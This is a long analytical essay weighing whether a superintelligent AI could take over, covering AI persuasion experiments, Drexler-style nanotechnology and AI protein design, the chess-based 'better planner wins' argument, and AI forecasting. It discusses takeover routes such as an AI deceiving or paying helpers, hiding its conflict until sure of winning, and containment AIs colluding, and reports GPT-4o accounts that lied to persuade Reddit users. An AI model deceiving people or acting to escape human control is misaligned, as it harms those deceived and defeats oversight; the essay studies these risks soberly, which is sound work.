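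The prediction is also unclear in two ways. First, it could cover people who are deceived about their interests, or only those who knowingly act against them. Almost every fraud works by deception, so a version that excluded deception would leave out most of what matters for safety. Second, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human limitations, such as limited patience. If they discounted every advantage that comes from patience or speed, they could dismiss almost any result against the prediction, because those may be the main advantages an AI has. In a fair test, experienced salespeople and an AI might compete for a month to sell volunteers a product that is plainly bad value, with the researchers refunding everyone afterwards.

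### Getting people to listen

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for the effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections and found very little, though laboratory results might lead us to expect more. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, lost heavily, and did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of them replied and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. So out of every 100,000 voters texted, between 170 and 340 had anything like the long conversations that work in experiments.

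The chatbot figures are more informative than the election result. Most of the money went on advertisements rather than conversations, and too many other things affect an election for its result to reveal much about one technique. Tadepalli also points to covert propaganda. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models described five, none of which had gained a real audience. Successful operations would be harder to discover, but the failure of the known ones is still some evidence that such propaganda has limited reach.

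Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to reach people, even though AI text costs almost nothing.

AI did much better on a Reddit forum where users post opinions and invite others to change them. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts there, and according to Linch, the accounts were more persuasive than 98% of human users. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Ethical rules normally forbid such deception in experiments, so ordinary experiments may underestimate how persuasive a dishonest AI could be.

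### How high is the ceiling?

The campaign chatbots failed because people paid little attention, had settled opinions and heard competing messages. Each of these obstacles protects people much better in some situations than in others.

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so an AI assistant doesn't have to win its users' attention. People also seem to resist an AI less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it, and it persuaded them more.

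Experience can make people more resistant to AI persuasion. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost about a point of that lead with each question. People became noticeably less willing to follow it after they had confidently rejected one of its false arguments. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a record of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive, while the same record didn't help human advisers. An AI that gave good advice for a year and misled its user once might therefore be much more dangerous than one that lied every day. The scam simulation lasted only a week, so estimates of how far trust could grow over years are mostly guesswork.

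Competing messages matter most in public disputes. Both parties in an election can use AI, and voters hear from both. A scam victim usually hears only one side, because scammers move the conversation to a private app early. An engineer whose AI assistant proposes a small breach of the rules may also hear no opposing argument, unless the company requires the engineer to ask a colleague.

Patience and scale also help an AI that doesn't need any particular person. Romance scammers contact huge numbers of people and drop the unpromising ones. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of persuading any given person to do something harmful, such as renting it a server under a false name. If it can ask 300 people, and their decisions are independent, its chance of at least one success is

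1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

So even a weak persuader can succeed if nothing happens when it fails. But now suppose that 5% of the people it approaches report it, and that one report is enough to stop it. Its chance of recruiting somebody before anyone reports it is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 17%

(All these percentages are invented.) In such a case, making it easier to report an AI could protect people as much as making them harder to persuade.

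Persuading one person out of hundreds is very different from controlling anyone at will. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that many people would get "one-shotted" by super-persuasive superintelligences, and that he might be one of them. No experiment has shown anything close to this. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. That is a large difference, but about half the opponents still did not support the policy, even though they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. A better persuader would presumably win over more of them, but nobody knows how many could resist every possible argument.

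These experiments therefore give far too little support to a scenario that depends on controlling one particular person, such as the only guard with a key. Such a scenario is also easy to guard against. If two people must approve an action and the AI has a 1% chance of persuading each, its chance of persuading both is one in 10,000, as long as it can't use the first person to win over the second.

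## Could an AI quickly invent new biology or nanotechnology?

An AI that depended on human helpers would be at risk if anyone reported it. In several takeover scenarios, the AI therefore invents machines that don't need human help. These are usually molecular machines that build copies of themselves from common materials. Yudkowsky's version is "diamondoid bacteria", solar-powered machines that would spread through the air, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at once.

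Nanotechnology is the critics' favourite example of an ad hoc power because it would conveniently give the AI the effectors that Mueller says a mere program lacks. Once the first machine existed, the AI would need no factory or workforce, and nobody has built anything like it. The vocabulary makes the power look even more ad hoc. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), an investigation by a pseudonymous computational physicist, found no scientific paper that used the phrase, and traced it to a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. But the idea behind the phrase is older, and scientists have argued about it in detail.

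### Drexler's machines and Smalley's fingers

Chemists normally make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In 1981 the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed using a tiny machine to hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points, building an object piece by piece. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that later tried to develop the idea, describes a factory that might fit on a desk and turn natural gas into diamond-like products with every atom in its intended place. If the factory could also build a second one, the two could build two more, and their number would keep doubling.

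Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". He argued that a machine would need many fingers in a very small space to control every atom in a reaction, and that the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger that held it and stay attached. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, replies that both objections concern building with atoms, not self-replication, which bacteria manage without any such fingers.

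Drexler answered in an open letter, which began the exchange published as Drexler and Smalley's *Drexler Smalley Debate* (2003). He wrote that his machines neither had nor needed "Smalley fingers". Enzymes, which speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, already position reactive molecules without them. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley then agreed that a machine could use something like an enzyme or a ribosome as a tool. But Smalley also raised the new objection that the enzymes we know work in water, and chemistry in water produces materials like flesh and bone, not crystals of silicon or diamond. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes and would work dry, but neither man persuaded the other.

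The New Atlantis (2004) judged that no one had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's version. That was a reasonable reply to the claim that the design was "simply not possible", but the lack of a successful refutation doesn't show that anyone can build it.

### Ten months with a diamond

titotal's investigation describes what happened when people tried. Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every paper on the group's publication list was theoretical. One of them studied about the smallest useful step, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leaves it there. The carbon bonds to the tool as well as to the surface, and the calculations showed that pulling the tool away takes less energy if the carbon comes off with it. In simulations,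 a tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. This is Smalley's sticky-finger problem in numbers. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. He had criticized Drexler's proposals but thought they deserved a test. His team began in 2008, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images of its surface. Without a sharp image, the team couldn't check whether an atom had landed in the right place. The microscope's tip caused much of the trouble. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there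 and bring it back. The team then switched to silicon and did much better.

In 2023 Moriarty told titotal that the world was still "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. Researchers at IBM had used a scanning probe microscope to spell out the company's initials in single atoms 33 years earlier, yet nobody had used one to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, the kind of factory Drexler proposed was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. Yudkowsky had predicted in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. That prediction was wrong, so at least one claim in this area was falsifiable.

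These are serious reasons to doubt that diamond offers a quick route to nanotechnology. They are weaker evidence about other materials, and titotal's 60-year figure is based on today's pace of research, which a superintelligence would presumably change.

### The scenario of 2008

Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, from his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), starts with proteins, which cells already use to build things. An AI works out how proteins fold, designs some that will do particular jobs, and orders them from commercial laboratories. Someone it has paid or deceived combines them. The proteins form a simple machine that follows instructions and builds a better machine, and so on until the AI has general-purpose nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week once a fast AI could solve the folding problem. An AI that thought a million times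 faster than a person would do about 19,000 years of thinking in that week.

The chapter chooses nanotechnology because an AI that thinks very fast would gain most from tools that also act fast, molecular operations are quick, and atoms are a ready supply of identical parts. Attributing this power to an AI is therefore not purely ad hoc. But the scenario also depends on a chain of assumptions, and evidence since 2008 supports some of them much better than others.

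| Assumption | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can predict the shape of a protein | True for most single proteins since about 2021 |
| AI can design a protein to do a chosen job | True for sticking to a target, with many failures |
| Laboratories make proteins to order | Already true in 2008 |
| Somebody will help without knowing the purpose | Plausible, if the AI can ask many people |
| Designed proteins will form a machine that builds whatever it is told to | Nobody has done this |
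| That machine will lead to self-replicating machines built to order | Nobody has done this |
| The whole process takes about a week | No evidence |

Yudkowsky deserves credit for the first row. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment could take years. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system published in 2021 that is nowhere near a superintelligence, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. Outeiral (2026) calls it the most significant advance in computational biology this century.

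*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* disputes the reasoning behind the prediction, that folding can't be very hard to compute because nature does it constantly. In standard mathematical models, the general folding problem is hard and probably has no fast solution method. Evolution had billions of years to keep the proteins that happen to fold well, so its success doesn't show that the general problem is easy. The objection is sound, but an AI that can choose its own proteins doesn't need to solve the general problem, because it can choose proteins whose folding is easy to compute.

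More than five years after AlphaFold 2, nobody has achieved what the later rows of the table describe, which shows that protein folding was not the only hard part. This doesn't refute the one-week estimate, because AlphaFold can't plan or run a project.

### What happens when AI designs proteins

The second row has the best recent evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes an attempt to make small proteins that would bind (stick) to five target proteins. The news report *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026) gives the details. GPT-6.2 received the targets' three-dimensional structures and wrote code to design matching shapes. A specialised model then supplied the amino acid sequences, other specialised models picked the candidates, and the company Onava made and tested 322 of them. Thirty-five (about 11%) bound. Every target had at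 least one success, but one target accounted for 18 of the 35.

凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, achieved 19% in its original paper. The two tests did not use all the same targets, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6.2 did much better when it had less to invent. When it redesigned the binding parts of existing antibody fragments against one target, 128 of 182 versions (70%) bound.

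Anthropic had AI do more of the work, giving two Claude models general instructions on how to run a design project and access to existing design software. People made none of the design decisions. The models spent a day or two on each project, and outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. The models found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Of their 1,320 designs, 27% bound, compared with 49% of the designs they had ranked first.

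These are impressive figures, since a few years earlier designers often had to test thousands of candidates to find one that worked. But they also show how much an AI would lose by skipping the tests. Suppose a molecular machine needs ten new proteins, each with an independent 11% chance of working. The chance that all ten work the first time is

0.11¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one in four billion. At Anthropic's best rate of 49%, it is still only about one in 1,250. Now suppose that the AI can have 40 candidates tested for each of the ten parts, all at once. The chance of finding at least one that works for a given part is

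1 − 0.89⁴⁰ ≈ 99%

and the chance of finding all ten is about 91%. So one round of laboratory work helps far more than raising the success rate of each design from 11% to 49%.

A superintelligence might design proteins so well that it hardly needed to test them, but its designs would have to be very reliable. A bacterium's ribosome contains more than 50 proteins, and a machine with 50 parts that each had a 95% chance of working would have only about an 8% chance of working the first time. Even that figure is optimistic, because it treats the parts as independent. The parts of a real machine also have to work together, and if they don't, the designer has to find out why and test again.

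Binding is also a simpler task than building something. 羅 notes that OpenAI's proteins still need tests of whether they bind only to the intended target, are stable, and have any useful biological effect. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says that computer-only tests of protein models are "often of limited value" because it is unclear whether higher scores mean anything in practice. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that no fully AI-designed drug had passed the last stage of clinical trials by April 2026. A hostile AI could skip the trials that show a drug is safe, but it would still have to find out whether its inventions worked outside a test tube.

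AI can also speed up the experiments. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* reports that GPT-5 made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times more efficient over several rounds of trial and error, while scientists carried out its instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a project in which GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory and designed 480 plates of experiments, only two of which had fundamental flaws. Automation like this can remove most of the waiting between experiments. But those plates held cell extracts, not living cells, and researchers who experiment on living organisms still have to wait for them to grow.

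### Could a superintelligence master DNA in a week?

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares say their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA", after which it could design genomes for new forms of life. They think the main obstacle to custom-built biology is understanding the language of DNA and RNA, rather than making the tools.

The journalist Timothy Lee disputes this in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Lee expects rapid progress in AI and thinks people who consider superintelligence distant are too complacent, but he disagrees about how powerful it would be. He argues that living organisms are too complex for anyone to predict fully, however intelligent, so a designer eventually has to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

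Lee finds support for this in the book itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow AIs instead of crafting them, and so can't foresee what they will get. They compare this to evolution, whose results "you can't predict" in detail "no matter how clever you are". Lee asks how an AI could then arrange living things like Lego bricks.

The inconsistency is smaller than he suggests. The remark about evolution is about rerunning the whole process, which is chaotic and depends on countless accidents. A designer only needs to know what one particular genome will do. Yudkowsky made a similar point about bridges in his 2008 chapter. Engineers can't say whether an arbitrary structure will hold 30 tons, but they can design a bridge that certainly will, with a margin for error. An AI could likewise choose designs whose behaviour is easy to predict.

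Designing from existing knowledge works better for bridges than for organisms. The parts of a bridge affect one another in a few known ways, whereas the parts of a cell evolved together and interact in ways that nobody has fully mapped. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with an extremely small genome. Their first design, which relied on existing biological knowledge, did not produce a living cell. They succeeded after much trial and error, and even then they did not know what 149 of the bacterium's 473 genes did. A better reasoner might have inferred some of those functions from published data, but it is hard to say how many.

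AlphaFold is the best evidence that a superintelligence might need few new experiments. It learned to predict the structures of proteins by training on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. The data already contained most or all of the information needed, but people had failed to extract it. Existing biological data may also contain the answers to other problems.

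But AlphaFold learned from unusually good data, with the same kind of information about every protein and a clear right answer for each. Biologists have nothing comparable that links whole genomes to everything an organism does. When the existing data fit two theories of how a new cell would behave, reasoning alone can't show which is right, so somebody has to grow the cell. An AI could run thousands of such experiments at once, but in a week it could finish only a few rounds of them, even with bacteria, and hardly any with plants or animals.

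A week therefore seems very unlikely to be enough, unless existing data already contain nearly everything a designer needs to know. Lee's argument is weaker against an estimate of several years, because he shows that experiments are necessary but not how many it would take. A superintelligence would probably need far fewer than people do.

### What living cells prove

Defenders respond to doubts about self-replicating machines by pointing out that the human body already contains many of them. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* describes bacteria as tiny machines that take apart the material around them and use it to build copies of themselves, so one bacterium becomes more than a million after 20 generations. Yudkowsky and Soares call trees "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood", and conclude that an intelligence that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build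 self-replicating factories for its own purposes.

Cells prove that molecular machines can replicate, so it is wrong to call the whole idea magic. But they don't prove that a version made of diamond would work, or that anyone could design a new kind quickly. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903.

People can agree that a technology is possible and still disagree about how quickly AI could develop it, as a conversation beneath titotal's post shows. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, asked whether a million superintelligences could develop nanotechnology within a few years. He and titotal both put the chance that something self-replicating and more impressive than today's microbes is physically possible at about 95% or higher. Kokotajlo then guessed that there was a 50% chance of AIs producing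 some very powerful kind of nanofactory, and only a 5% chance that it would be diamond-like. titotal guessed that even a million cooperating superintelligences would not manage it within a few years. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his number and said that titotal seemed to have done the same.

Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed mainly about experiments. Kokotajlo pointed out that superintelligences could do many times more research than all of humanity has done so far, and that nobody knows how much more the problem needs. titotal thought that an AI working in secret would either have to hire people to do the laboratory work, and go at their pace, or first have people build a specialised automated laboratory, which would probably take several years.

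Kokotajlo's shift from diamond to other materials raises a separate problem, which a reader of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, illustrated with a ship's passenger called Alice. Alice keeps saying that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, she says that it will hit a sandbank instead. She may be right, but she should be a little less sure than before. Others replied that diamond had only ever been an illustration. That makes its failure less important, but if defenders chose it as one of their clearest examples, the failure should still lower their confidence somewhat.

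Kokotajlo imagined that the superintelligences had "an obedient human nation of servants" to do the laboratory work. titotal asked why an AI that could control a nation would need nanotechnology at all. In the 2008 scenario, an AI with an internet connection and one gullible helper becomes powerful through nanotechnology. If the research takes more experiments, the AI must control more laboratories, money and people before it starts, so less of its power can come from nanotechnology.

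## Can we know that a better planner would win without knowing its plan?

When critics find a flaw in one route to power, such as nanotechnology, defenders often answer that a superintelligence would find another, and that nobody needs to know which. Their usual example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. An ordinary player can't predict its next move but can be almost certain that it will win. If this reasoning holds for a contest between a superintelligence and humanity, critics are wrong to demand a detailed plan. Otherwise, defenders are assuming the kind of unspecified power that critics object to.

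### How a result can be more certain than the moves

The idea goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Early in his career he proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out exactly what a much cleverer character would do, a writer would have to be that clever too.

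*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, uses Deep Blue as an example. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not do that, but they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the outcome of its moves better than the moves themselves.

This looks paradoxical because the result of a game depends only on the moves. The article explains it with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each turn, a spectator assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random, using those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet any sensible spectator would bet on Deep Blue to beat RandomBlue. The spectator knows that Deep Blue picks moves because they lead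 to wins, but can't calculate a whole game ahead, so the forecasts of single moves don't reflect this knowledge. An unexpected move from Deep Blue has therefore probably exposed a weakness that the spectator missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

In an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked whether calling Garry Kasparov a highly intelligent chess player might be a disguised form of ignorance, since he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster. It is more than that, because it predicts who will win, and a run of defeats would count against it. This is a good answer to anyone who says that people can know nothing about a mind greater than their own. But someone who bets on Stockfish already knows a lot:

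- who is playing whom, and by what rules
- what Stockfish is trying to achieve
- how it has done against similar opponents
- what each side starts with.

People are confident that Stockfish will win mainly because it has beaten strong players so often. Someone who knew only that it calculates quickly would not be justified in being as confident. No superintelligence has a track record, so confidence that one would win has to come from a theory or from the results of weaker AIs, as with other predictions about endpoints.

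How confidently we can predict the winner also depends on whether we know the rules. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a beginner can't predict a chess program's moves but knows it won't knock over the board. The real world has no agreed list of legal moves. Defenders take this as a reason to expect worse surprises, which seems fair. But it is also a reason to be less sure who will win, because a spectator who doesn't know what moves exist can't tell whether any of them would win.

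### Who is playing whom?

Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, thinks most of the assumptions behind the chess example are unstated. In an online discussion of MIRI's views, he asked why anyone should assume a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. He also asked why all humans should count as one player and all AIs as the other, whether the AI would want to win, and what winning means. An AI might "win" by ending up with more resources than people have or by killing everyone, and the difference would matter greatly to people.

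A defender can set aside the questions about motives by supposing that the AI wants control of the world and that people want to keep it. The question about sides is harder to set aside, because the chess example doesn't show who would end up on which side. Chess has two players by rule, but AIs with different goals might oppose each other, and some people would help an AI for money.

Timothy Lee accepts that there might be a contest but denies that chess is a good model of it. He writes in Understanding AI that both players in chess see the whole board, and that the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Generals have neither advantage, and events usually surprise them. He concludes that progress often depends more on real-world experience than on brainpower.

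Hidden information doesn't necessarily help the weaker side, though. titotal, who is also sceptical of takeover stories, lists secret information among the features of the real world that favour the more intelligent party. Poker supports this. Programs have beaten top professionals at two-player poker since 2017, although the hidden cards and the large role of luck meant that it took many thousands of hands to show the programs were better. The better player has an edge, but nobody can be nearly certain who will win a particular hand.

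How much the edge helps depends on what counts as winning. Suppose a better planner has a 60% chance of winning each round of a contest, regardless of how the other rounds go. It has a 68% chance of winning most of five rounds and a 98% chance of winning most of 101. A chess game is like the longer contest because it gives the stronger player dozens of chances to gain a small advantage. But if the planner has to win every round, perhaps because people would shut it down the first time they caught it, its chance of getting through five rounds is only 8%.

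Lee also objects that chess players start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can be decisive, while an AI that turned against people would start far behind governments and large companies. He notes that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped win the Second World War without gaining much political power, and that less brilliant leaders had no trouble staying in charge. The example shows that clever ideas need resources behind them, but it is weak evidence about control, because all three scientists wanted the Allies to win and none tried to take power from Churchill or Roosevelt.

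Lee's most interesting objection is that a person can avoid losing badly to Stockfish by running a second copy and playing whatever it recommends, which makes the match about even. He expects rival companies to match the first superhuman AI within a few months, so he thinks the best AI should be compared with humans who take advice from the second-best.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, recall that teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. If the same happened in other fields, "humans advised by the second-best AI" would in practice mean the second-best AI, delayed by people approving its advice.

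Lee's defence would then depend on how far behind the second-best AI was. On the chess rating scale, a player 100 points ahead can expect to score 64%, and one 400 points ahead 91%. The defence would also depend on honest advice, so the AI Futures Project's warning that people have no defence if their own AIs have the wrong goals applies here. Lee expects people to be able to copy a leading model and give the copy different goals. That may be right, but it is a claim about alignment, whereas he set out to show that the AI would lack power.

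### How much is a queen worth?

Chess players can measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts without some of the pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, a self-described amateur, played such games against Stockfish. Stockfish's rating was about 3,550 and titotal's about 1,100, a gap at which the weaker player should win about one game in 1.3 million. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half. When Stockfish lacked only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

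titotal concluded that at some level of imbalance the task becomes too hard for any intelligence. This is certainly true in chess, where nobody can checkmate with only a king. But a queen turned out to be worth much less than the experiment suggested. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is a queen down it has little reason to set traps that a weak player would fall into.

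Volunteers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play at odds. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* says they started with a setting called contempt, which makes Leela treat its opponent as weaker than itself, and then trained much stronger separate networks for particular handicaps. These networks practised against programs that imitate human players. Kaufman writes in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that by the spring of 2025 a player needed a blitz rating of 2,767 on the website Lichess to break even with Leela when it played White without a queen. titotal's blitz rating there was 1,200.

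Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, has published results against much stronger players. The results below come from Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), and from two posts on the Leela Chess Zero website, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

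| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Time for each human player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Players in the world top 50 | A few minutes | They scored 4% in 80 games and won none |
| A rook | Players in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, the best an international master | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |
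| A queen for a knight | Grandmasters and international masters | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14 |
| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players at fast chess | Bullet, the fastest kind of game | Drawn match |

The time limits matter a great deal. The players in Jerusalem had an average rating of 2,166, against 2,714 for the top players in the fast games, but scored slightly higher, 29% to 25% (counting a draw as half a win). Leela moved quickly in both cases, while the Jerusalem players had more time to think. Kaufman estimates that the extra time was equivalent to about 600 rating points, enough to multiply a player's odds of winning by about 30. His estimate may be a little high, because many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably better than their ratings. People with more resources than an AI would therefore gain from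 anything that slowed the conflict and gave them time to use those resources well.

Humanity would also need the skill to use its resources. titotal quotes an older estimate by Kaufman that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player of international master strength, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. Humanity's armies and factories might likewise be worth less than they appear if governments respond slowly or disagree about the threat.

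With a method suited to the task rather than new powers, Leela overcame a handicap that had defeated Stockfish. This should worry critics who infer a general limit from one machine's failure. But Leela needed practice against realistic opponents, and by December 2025 its odds versions had also played over a million games on Lichess. An AI couldn't practice a takeover like that, although it could learn much about people from their writing.

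Even Leela can lose when it starts with too few pieces. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela after about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader traded off pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could easily check each one for danger. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's case for restricting what an AI can reach, because a person who leaves an opponent few options doesn't have to out-think it.

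We can't work out the real handicap from any of these games. titotal admits that human generals have beaten much larger armies, so humanity would have to outnumber its opponent by far more than 30% to have an advantage equivalent to an extra queen in chess. But an AI that people discovered early would depend on them for its electricity while facing every army in the world. One reader objected that a superintelligence would hide the conflict until it was sure of winning. That would remove much of the handicap, but only if the AI could gather what it needed unnoticed, which is one of the hardest parts of the plan.

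So we can reasonably expect a better planner to achieve more than its resources suggest, even when we can't say how. To be nearly certain that it would win, we'd need some idea of how large its handicap is, and the chess example doesn't tell us that.

### Is long-range strategy different?

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at many technical tasks, including hacking and software engineering, but they doubt that it would gain a comparable advantage in long-range strategy. They start from the same comparison as Lee but divide the AIs differently. Some AIs have only short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, and people can judge the product on its own merits. Others pursue plans that take years and involve many people. They say humans would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals could beat people helped by short-term AIs.

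They then argue that extra intelligence helps less and less as plans get longer, because business and politics, like the weather in Heninger's argument, eventually become too unpredictable for a clever forecaster to beat a simple rule. A company might therefore gain a lot from an AI engineer but little from an AI chief executive.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, members of parliament averaged about 0.7, and doctors averaged 1.2. If running large organisations depended mainly on processing information, they say, the people who do it would come from the top 0.1%.

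The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that this was the weakest part of the essay. He argued that good executives also need experience and other abilities, and companies don't choose them perfectly, so executives needn't have the highest scores even if intelligence matters a lot. The same Swedish figures partly support him, since the average score of chief executives rises with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at the smallest companies to 0.85 at the largest.

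Christiano shared the essay's doubts about an AI that outwits humanity with an elaborate strategy, and thought that AIs would probably have their greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks. But he did not find this very reassuring. He argued that if AIs are superhuman at short tasks, people will come to rely on some of them to contain the others, and if many AIs have the wrong goals, those meant to contain the others may join them instead. He also thought that training could give AIs long-term goals that nobody intended. He put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 10 to 20%.

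The AIs in his reply win without a brilliant plan because they are already doing most of the work, much as in Karnofsky's main scenario. If Barak and Edelman are right about strategy, they have a strong objection to stories in which one AI out-plans the world, but a much weaker one to this kind of scenario.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, disputed the argument about strategy itself. She pointed out that weather varies around a stable average, but wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time. A planner who can't foresee events years ahead can still predict that more money, computers and knowledge will be useful, and start collecting them. Barak answered that a simple method can capture the predictable part of such trends, which leaves little for a cleverer planner to add. His answer seems right about forecasting the trends but less convincing about exploiting them, since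 many people could see that computers would become important and only a few built companies that profited from it.

### Can AI out-forecast the experts?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuasion or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that trained people are already near the limit in both. The forecasting prediction is easier to test than most, because forecasters answer many questions and everyone eventually learns the answers.

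One test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the rest from databases of things like economic statistics and share prices. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this had probably happened, and that the results fit equality better than an AI lead.

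Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it objects that the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, to entirely different questions, and that many questions are about weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data matters more than judgement.

The company also reports separate results for questions from prediction markets. Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. On the market questions, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports a score of about 0.039 for the superforecasters in the spring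 of 2026 and 0.059 for the best AI, which is about 50% worse.

Even those figures may be weak evidence of judgement, because the forecasters could see the market's estimate. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price supplied with the question, and that none demonstrably beat it. Someone who just copied the price would have ranked near the top on these questions.

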